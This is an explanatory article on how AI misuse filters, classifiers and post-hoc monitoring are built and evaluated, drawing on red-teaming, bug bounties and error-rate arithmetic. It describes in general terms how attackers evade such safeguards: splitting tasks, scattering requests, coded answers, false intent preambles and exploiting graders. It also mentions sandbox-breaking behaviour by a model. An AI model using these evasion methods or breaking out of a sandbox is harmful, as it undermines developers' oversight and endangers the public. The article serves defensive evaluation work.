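# Filters and AI-assisted monitoring against the misuse of AI models: how they are evaluated

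## What filters and AI monitors do, and the two ways they fail

A misuse safeguard is any measure that keeps users of an AI model from getting dangerous help from it, especially with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. Developers of large language models use several at once. They train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who may use the most capable versions, and add a filter that blocks or redirects requests and answers during a conversation. They also run monitors, which are AI systems that review conversations or actions and report to people, often afterward.

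Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of real misuse that the company, which develops the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign, which Anthropic links to Russia, against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

Much of the knowledge at stake is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A security engineer and an attacker look for the same flaw in a program. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that sharply lower blood pressure in humans. A filter that goes by topic alone will therefore block a lot of legitimate work.

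How much harm a dangerous answer can do depends on uplift: what a person can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. The baseline matters a great deal here. In its misuse report Anthropic compares the harm done with AI to the harm done without any, which is a more generous baseline than the other models an attacker could have used instead. A dispute of June 2026 turned on this difference. Amazon researchers had prompted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Against those tools the uplift was about nil. Against a person working with no AI it may have been considerable. (Anthropic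 was judging a hole in its own product, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison.)

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. The Amazon researchers had found a narrow one, whereas a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the cut-off for "most" varies between studies.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user gives a hosted model the code of a web server and asks it to find security flaws in the code. A hosted model runs on computers that the model's developer controls, and the user reaches it through a website or a programming interface. Everything the user sends and receives passes through the developer's systems, which makes the following layers possible.

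The first safeguards apply to the account. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such defences, calls these access safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It separates them from system safeguards, which constrain people who already have access, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. In June 2026, Anthropic sold one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5, with much stronger ones, went to the public. So the answer to the web-server question depends partly on who is asking. However, account checks can't establish everything about a user. When the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to keep foreign nationals away from both models, the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, and it suspended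 access for everybody.

Next, a classifier, which is a smaller AI model inside the filter, reads the request and scores it as allowed or not allowed. Fable 5's filter blocks requests that Anthropic considers ambiguous, including searches for vulnerabilities, so it would probably block an ordinary user's question at this stage. In what is called fallback, the filter then passes the blocked request to a less capable model and tells the user so. Developers can also use milder measures than blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions to the model's prompt after a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, to steer the answer away from harm.

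If the request gets through, the model itself may decline, because its developer trained it to. This training can treat some users differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model was trained to apply stricter limits, across a broader range of dual-use risks, to users flagged as potentially high risk.

A classifier then checks the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that scores each answer together with the request that prompted it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A later section covers the design.

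Review comes last, and may come days later. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic requires queries to Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can check them for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators work out what an account was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it, then ban the accounts and share what they learned. An Anthropic study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 after finding them through both automated safeguards and human investigation.

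David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, wrote in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that the most encouraging part of Anthropic's misuse report was that the attempts were detected and disrupted. That seems too generous for the cyber cases. The espionage group had already used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, so the review ended an operation that the earlier layers had failed to prevent.

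A safeguard can also trigger without stopping the attacker. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT with two attack scenarios, one involving an explosive device and the other the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they encountered refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but still obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. The agency acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms, but the tests do show that one determined team could get past the safeguards on all four.

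### Why add a filter, and where filters stop working

Refusal training alone would be cheaper and simpler, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that whether such training methods can reliably deliver robustness "remains an open question". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment, rates training against attacks as effective but notes that robustness problems persist. It describes content filters as very effective, though they are open to some attacks and need a lot of computing power. It proposes combining these imperfect layers, a strategy known as defence in depth.

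If a model's own refusals miss one harmful request in ten and the filter also misses one in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, provided that they fail independently. Their failures probably aren't fully independent, because a disguise that fools the model may well fool the filter too. The two together would then miss more than one in a hundred. For the same reason, a test of one layer can't replace a test of the whole system. OpenAI ran its published jailbreak evaluations of Astra on the model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production, and warned readers that they measure only one layer.

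A developer can also change a filter without retraining the main model. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it loosened its biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

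The account check, the classifiers and the review depend on the developer running the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines without those safeguards. The model is still trained to refuse, but researchers have shown that simple modifications to a model can defeat safeguards of that kind. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, since the model then never learns it, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* there are still fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also notes a general absence of reporting by developers on resistance to tampering.

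Open-weight models limit what even a perfect filter on a hosted model can achieve. They lagged less than a year behind the leading closed models, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If that lag holds for dangerous skills too, the filter delays access to them by months. After that, access depends on how open-weight developers handle the same skills.

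### Two errors, four measures

A filter can be wrong in two ways. A false refusal is a legitimate request that the safeguards block, refuse or send to a weaker model. A miss is a harmful request or answer that the filter or monitor lets through. A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold for the same classifier reduces misses but increases false refusals. Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin, blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

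It is easy to eliminate either error by ignoring the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two detectors on text unlike their training data. One wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless text but caught none of the harmful requests. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of the harmless text. Their makers built both to detect prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads), so the results are weak evidence about developers' misuse filters, but they do show that judging a detector requires both error rates.

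Four measures describe the errors, and they differ mainly in what one divides by:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter lets through.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

The flag rate includes correctly flagged harmful exchanges, so it differs from the false-positive rate, though writers often treat the two as the same. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter on real traffic for a month and reported a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused, but elsewhere in the paper they refer to an improved false-positive rate. When harmful traffic is very rare, the two rates are nearly equal and confusing them matters little. But the flag rate alone doesn't show how many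 flags were mistakes. If a filter flags 5,000 of ten million exchanges, those could all be harmless questions from students, or they could all be attempted crimes.

The flag rate is popular because a developer can get it directly from the logs. Measuring precision requires someone to examine the flags and decide which were right. The miss rate is harder still to measure because misses raise no flag. Anthropic's case studies of disrupted operations cannot supply it, as they cover only what the company found. Evaluators therefore rely on red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure it.

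### Ten million exchanges

In an invented example, a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter is a good one, catching 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flagging only 0.05% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All | about 5,095 | about 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

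The miss rate is 5%, the false-positive rate is 0.05% and the flag rate is about 0.051%. Precision is only 1.9%, because 95 of the 5,095 flags are correct. The other 5,000 are wrong, even though the filter flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000.

The cause is the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful to begin with. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches and *f* for the false-positive rate:

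precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* at one in 100,000, catching more harmful exchanges hardly improves precision. A filter that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 2%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold instead would raise it to 16%. A false-positive rate that looks respectable on a benchmark can be far too high for this service. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta released for others to use, caught 97.4% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 3.0%. On this service, that rate would mean 300,000 false flags a day.

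Whether a precision of 1.9% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Automatically blocking one answer or falling back to a weaker model can be defensible, because a mistake does the user little harm and a correct flag may prevent serious harm. But the mistakes are not spread evenly across users. If all 5,000 fell on 100,000 daily exchanges about biology, 5% of those would be wrongly flagged, and a biologist would run into the filter often. Automatically closing accounts after a single flag is harder to defend, because it would shut out about 53 innocent users for each guilty one.

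Human reviewers would also have to read about 54 flagged exchanges for every harmful one, and they could not do it while the user waits (a later section covers staffing). A second automated check can reduce the number of flags first. Suppose it clears 98% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the correct ones. About 100 false and 90 correct flags remain, which people can read in a day, but the check misses five more harmful exchanges. The 98% is optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that one classifier wrongly flags are the ones another is most likely to flag too. Cunningham and colleagues use two stages inside the filter itself. A first check that takes little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a better one, and only about one in 110 of those exchanges ends in a refusal.

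The five misses understate an attacker's chance of success, because attackers try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one success. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* puts the real figure for sophisticated attackers with ten attempts at around half, but it gives that number alongside results on prompt injection, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. Repeated attempts also give reviewers more evidence. Nine flags on one account in an hour are much stronger evidence of misuse than nine flags on nine accounts, and a reviewer who sees the whole account can use that, though a virologist's ordinary working day may produce the same pattern.

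## Stating what must be blocked

The previous example assumed that 100 of the exchanges were harmful. On a real service, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful before anyone can count misses or false refusals. Interpreting red-teaming results depends on the same decision. If testers get a model to find a flaw in a web server, they have beaten the safeguards only if the developer meant to block that. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, describe existing evaluations as a "patchwork of evidence" that people struggle to use in decisions. The lack of a written requirement stating what must be blocked is probably one reason.

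A usable requirement specifies which harms the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and how reliably. Usage policies mostly cover the harms. OpenAI, for example, forbids users to breach other people's systems, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". The AI Security Institute suggests turning such a ban into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to carry out a cyberattack with the model. It also wants developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions. A filter that stops a curious teenager may barely delay a state intelligence service, and a claim that assumes each attacker has one account does not hold for an attacker with fifty.

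In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI states that its safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors from using Astra" to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for unknown flaws in hardened (unusually well-protected) critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. This requirement specifies the harms, but it covers any malicious actor and describes the level of protection only with the word "robustly". In the same post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra therefore complied with 8.5%. OpenAI attached no number to the requirement, so readers can't tell whether this result meets it.

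A hypothetical numerical requirement could be that a lone attacker with one account and 100 hours must have less than a 1% chance of obtaining a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a major browser. Every figure is debatable, but testers could show that a safeguard fails this requirement. Showing that it passes would be expensive, because about 300 independent attackers would have to try, and all fail, before the developer could claim a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

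### The five steps

The Institute published its method while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, a name it gave up on 14 February 2025, so the method is older than both Fable 5 and Astra. Its paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, starts from the observation that clear problem statements have sped up progress in many parts of machine learning. Each of its five steps asks the developer to produce something:

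1. State the requirements. The developer writes down what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists and describes the access, system and maintenance safeguards it will use. It may keep commercially sensitive details from some readers, and protection against theft of the model falls outside the plan.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single components, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks by other AI systems. Outside parties should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
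4. Plan regular reassessment. The developer commits to repeating the tests after launch, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The Institute would like outsiders to review it and the public to see it, with redactions if necessary.

The developer sets its own requirement in the first step, and the other four steps refer back to it, so a lax requirement makes them easy. The Institute's summary of the steps also doesn't require a false-refusal rate, so a filter that blocked every request could pass. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, addresses both gaps for biology. It finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work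 or how they compare, and recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including false-positive rates on harmless prompts.

### Four kinds of cyber request

A classifier can't apply a rule like "prevent cyberattacks", because it sees a piece of text and never the attack. Somebody has to translate the requirement into descriptions of content. Anthropic published its translation for Fable 5 after the model returned to general use in July 2026:

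| Category | Examples | Reason for its place | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; debugging malware; sabotaging power or water systems | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the potential harm is very high | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that probe a client's defences); developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack, and only the context separates the two | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
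| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Use leans toward defence | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging ordinary code; managing patches; reverse-engineering malware | The work improves security and offers little or no chance of abuse | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

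Requests about one web server can fall into all four categories. Fixing a known flaw is benign. Looking for new flaws is low-risk or high-risk, depending on how hard they are to find. Writing a working exploit is high-risk, and preparing ransomware for the server is prohibited.

Anthropic prohibits evading antivirus software and moving data out of a network because both can do great harm and appear often in real attacks, though it concedes that defenders regularly practise them too. It classes taking malware apart as benign but debugging it as prohibited, although both tasks may start from the same file. This distinction seems right because debugging leaves an attacker with better malware.

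Anthropic also lists what this classifier doesn't cover, such as scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and solving captchas. Separate classifiers block some of these. Evaluators need this list too, so that they don't count a scam email obtained by a tester as a miss by the cyber classifier.

### When other models can already do it

Vulnerability finding appears in both dual-use categories, and Anthropic separates the cases by how much uplift Fable 5 provides. Anthropic thinks it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many widely available models can also find, but the filter should block requests to find flaws that only Fable 5 can. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports, and it cites US government support for responsible disclosure. That argument is weaker when a private user finds a flaw and tells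 nobody, which is presumably why Anthropic applies the uplift test.

The test is hard to apply during a conversation. Two users can send the same sentence with different code attached, and how hard the flaws are to find depends on the code. To learn whether another model would have found a particular flaw, someone has to run that model. Anthropic did so after the Amazon report, but a filter can't do it for every request, so its classifier has to estimate the answer.

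The line between high-risk and low-risk requests also moves. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June may be within reach of an open-weight model a year later, and a request to find it then becomes low-risk. This is reasonable up to a point, since blocking the request would no longer deny attackers much. But it means that the least careful developer of a capable model partly sets the line for everyone who uses this test.

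Anthropic's list makes no such exception for exploits. This is hard to reconcile with its account of the Amazon case, in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work and placed it inside the safety margin, partly because weaker models could do the same. Under the categories it published afterward, exploit development is high-risk regardless of what other models can do. Perhaps the demonstration fell short of a real exploit. A requirement published before the test would have left less room for dispute.

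### The safety margin

A classifier's score has no natural point at which harmless turns into harmful, so the developer chooses a threshold. Suppose that 1,000 harmful and 100,000 legitimate cyber requests arrive, and that the classifier scores each from 0 to 100. The figures are invented:

| Classifier | Blocks scores above | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 100 | 500 |
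| Original | 50 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Original | 20 | 5 | 15,000 |
| Improved | 50 | 10 | 1,000 |

Lowering the original classifier's threshold from 80 to 50 adds about 36 false refusals for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it from 50 to 20 adds 480 for each one. Only the improved classifier reduces both false refusals and missed harmful requests, because it better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

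How far to go depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful request through and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false refusal, the developer should block anything with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful. This policy can be right even if nearly all of those blocks are mistakes. Falling back to a weaker model strengthens the case for a wide margin, since a user who gets that model's answer loses less than one who gets no answer.

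Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It accepted the frustration this would cause so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, which disguise a request but lower its score only a little. They may get a borderline request through, but a plainly dangerous one still scores above the threshold.

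A developer that reports fewer blocks may have improved its classifier or only narrowed its margin. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2, released in November, made about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with equally robust safeguards. If the safeguards are as robust, the classifier improved, but the fall in blocks alone can't establish that. OpenAI claims that Astra's trained refusals led to both fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals in its own tests. For cybersecurity, though, it expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

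Biology is a case where *H* is very large and the classifier is still crude. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch because its assessments indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it judged that such misuse could be catastrophic. Legitimate work can look the same as dangerous work. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic also expected sophisticated attackers to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the company launched with a broad filter and narrowed it later.

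Wrongly refusing a legitimate request does more harm to safety in cybersecurity than in biology. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can often fix it within days, whereas a scientist who identifies a dangerous property of a virus usually can't protect the population against it that way. This difference supports the finer categories in cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's boundary

OpenAI decides what to block partly by who the user is. The public version of Astra reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI allows malware analysis and incident response for approved users in a tier named Daybreak Blue, and advanced security assessments for approved organisations in Daybreak Red.

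OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from the company's own test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the filter. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. With the filter removed, GPT-5.6 Sol's own training must account for nearly all the remaining refusals, so an evaluator who looked only at the filter would have misjudged which requests are blocked. The test counts completed requests, which don't necessarily produce working attacks.

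Anthropic and OpenAI both let the public use their models to fix code but not to develop exploits. Anthropic treats malware analysis as benign for all users, while OpenAI reduces refusals for it only for approved users and lists it under both defensive operations and authorised offensive testing. For dual-use work in general, OpenAI's abuse policy depends on whether the user has malicious intent or lacks authorisation, which a classifier usually can't determine from a single request.

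### Judging content instead of intent

The main objection to any written boundary is that the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI found this in a Korean-language malware operation whose accounts it disabled. The operation's requests included help with browser extensions, a sample privacy policy for an app store and troubleshooting for cryptocurrency wallets. Many of these requests would have been unremarkable from an ordinary software developer.

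Stated intent is an even worse guide, because the attacker writes it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that differed only in the preamble. Both asked the model to collect files likely to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage, then delete the activity logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other.

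The researchers, most of them at the security company Irregular, propose to ignore the stated purpose and rate what the answer would be worth. They use five dimensions:

- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out.
- Offensive risk is the expected harm if the user does mean to attack.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise in the answer.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
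- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such requests.

If a user submits a private codebase, checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully, and a model that also finds targets online and runs the exploits against them comes close to carrying out a complete attack. These ratings stay the same whatever explanation the user gives. A developer then combines the ratings into a policy. The strictest policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

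The method can separate requests that a list of topics would treat as the same. For example, two nearly identical prompts ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Established catalogues of attack techniques classify them alike. The experts rated the Windows request as common and low-risk, and the Cisco request as uncommon, medium-risk and much more demanding.

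Intent still plays a part, since Linder and colleagues treat a rare request as a weak sign of malice. They also admit that the frequency ratings are highly subjective and that experts disagreed over how much skill some tasks require. People assigned all the ratings, and the paper gives worked examples rather than error rates, so it is still unclear whether a classifier trained on such ratings would make fewer mistakes.

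Rating content also doesn't help the honest penetration tester, because the same request would be just as useful to an attacker. A rule based on these ratings has to refuse both or allow both, unless the developer checks who is asking. An attacker can also split a job into pieces that each contribute almost nothing. The researchers point to a real espionage campaign that worked this way and say their framework needs additional controls that examine many requests together.

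## How an input and output filter works

A developer that has written rules for what to block still needs a classifier that can apply them to any text, in any language and however disguised, while the user waits. Anthropic described its solution, Constitutional Classifiers, in two papers a year apart. The newer design replaced the older one but kept its method of turning written rules into a classifier.

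### From written rules to a classifier

The 2025 version starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe forbidden and permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. The permitted list covers school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. It also includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, which are harmful but outside this classifier's subject. Without such examples, the classifier might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

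Language models write most of the training data. A model trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals, writes requests for every category and answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The team then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds harmless requests from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. Finally, it fine-tunes an existing language model on the whole collection, which means continuing that model's training on this one task. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new data.

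Adding the permitted half of the constitution improved robustness to attack by over 40%, although that half contains nothing the filter should block. It helped because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false refusals down, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

The 2025 filter had two classifiers. The input classifier classified the prompt as a whole. It also blocked attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the subject, because the output classifier might not detect harmful content in a coded answer. The output classifier processed only the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the filter stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold.

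An output filter can't take back text the user has already read, so it has to stop a harmful answer early. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. They cut each blocked answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the part before the cut was already harmful.

### What the 2025 tests found

The first big test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and 183 took an active part. They were offered up to $15,000 to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of the 113 reports described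 a jailbreak that got all ten answers, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all the reports that participant submitted.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the best-known result of the 2025 paper comes from a filter that was too restrictive to offer to customers.

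In one report that at first seemed to show a complete bypass of the filter, a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. The same would have happened with a perfect classifier, so testing the classifier on its own would not reveal this kind of error.

Participants often scored points by exploiting the automatic grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to contain the expected phrases. The scores therefore probably overstate what the participants extracted. But the bounty required only half the full detail, so participants had little reason to improve an attack further.

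The team also reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different layers switched on. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no refusal training, 14% with refusal training, 2% after adding the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Refusal training made little difference here. The 16% is low because many of the prompts no longer asked for anything harmful, so the comparison is a better guide to the relative value of the layers than to the absolute risk.

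Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical filter, for chemical weapons only, from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a test on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Chemists would have seen a larger increase in refusals, since the filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while being equally robust to jailbreaks.

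In February 2025 Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past at least one question, spending about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that. One used a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal, and another used one that was borderline. The conditions favoured the attackers. They could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to discover in a laboratory, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could study them.

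Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why developers should care so much about universal jailbreaks, even though a single answer can also be dangerous. In the model, a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an attacker with an unprotected model has a 95% chance at each one. With the filter, they assume that the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise a partial one, which gives only a 50% chance. The average chance per step falls to 77%, which they estimate reduces the chance of completing all 50 steps by five orders of magnitude. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers can often notice that a step has failed and ask again.

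### Judging the answer together with the request

Attackers exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. Some scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking text, so the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the request, which the output classifier did not receive.

Disguises like these make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, first normally and then under two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. This offers some protection, because an attacker gains little from incorrect chemistry. But the loss differed widely between the two attacks, and the researchers expect attackers to find new ones that reduce the model's accuracy less.

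Their remedy, published in January 2026, is an exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone. Then, as the model writes, it scores the answer so far together with the request after each batch of tokens. The team needed no new training method, since the existing input classifier worked well when it also received the answer. However, the filter used 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now read every answer instead of the small model used before.

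### A cheap first stage

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes computing time. The next version was therefore a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because they use some computing time but don't bother the user.

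In this version, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, used about a third of the compute, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, 100 exchanges take about 33 units in the first stage and 10 in the second. The first stage then accounts for about 77% of the compute, so any further saving had to come from there.

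Cunningham and colleagues report that this system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a more efficient pipeline and a newer second-stage model, which alone reduced compute threefold.

In a cascade, the second classifier only checks exchanges that the first one flags, so improving the second can't catch attacks that the first misses. The team therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks from earlier red-teaming. This doesn't establish whether it also flags attacks unlike those.

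### Using the model's own activations

The final version replaces the small first classifier with something far cheaper. As a language model processes a token, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, from every layer of the model. The list *w* holds one learned weight for each activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds *b* to get a score called a logit. The function σ converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 3 becomes about 95%.

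The probe uses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The simple formula has two problems, which the team corrected during training. One is noise, because a single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless answer. To reduce it, the team averages the logit over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 6 and its fifteen neighbours score −2, the average is −1.5, and the estimated probability of harm falls from over 99% to about 18%. In live use, the filter keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

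The other problem is that each training exchange has only one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might open with the same innocent paragraph, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a score near 50%, since it leads to harm in one of the two cases. A filter using this probe would treat many innocent openings as suspicious.

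The team's weighted loss avoids this. The loss is the total error that training tries to reduce, and here each token's error counts according to how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

weight of a token = exp(*z*/τ) / (sum of exp(*z*/τ) over all tokens)

In this formula, *z* is the averaged logit, and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. The team set τ to 1, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. In a harmful exchange, a low score on the harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss if the probe gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm makes up most of the loss. This matches the filter's use in practice, where a single alarm is enough to stop an answer.

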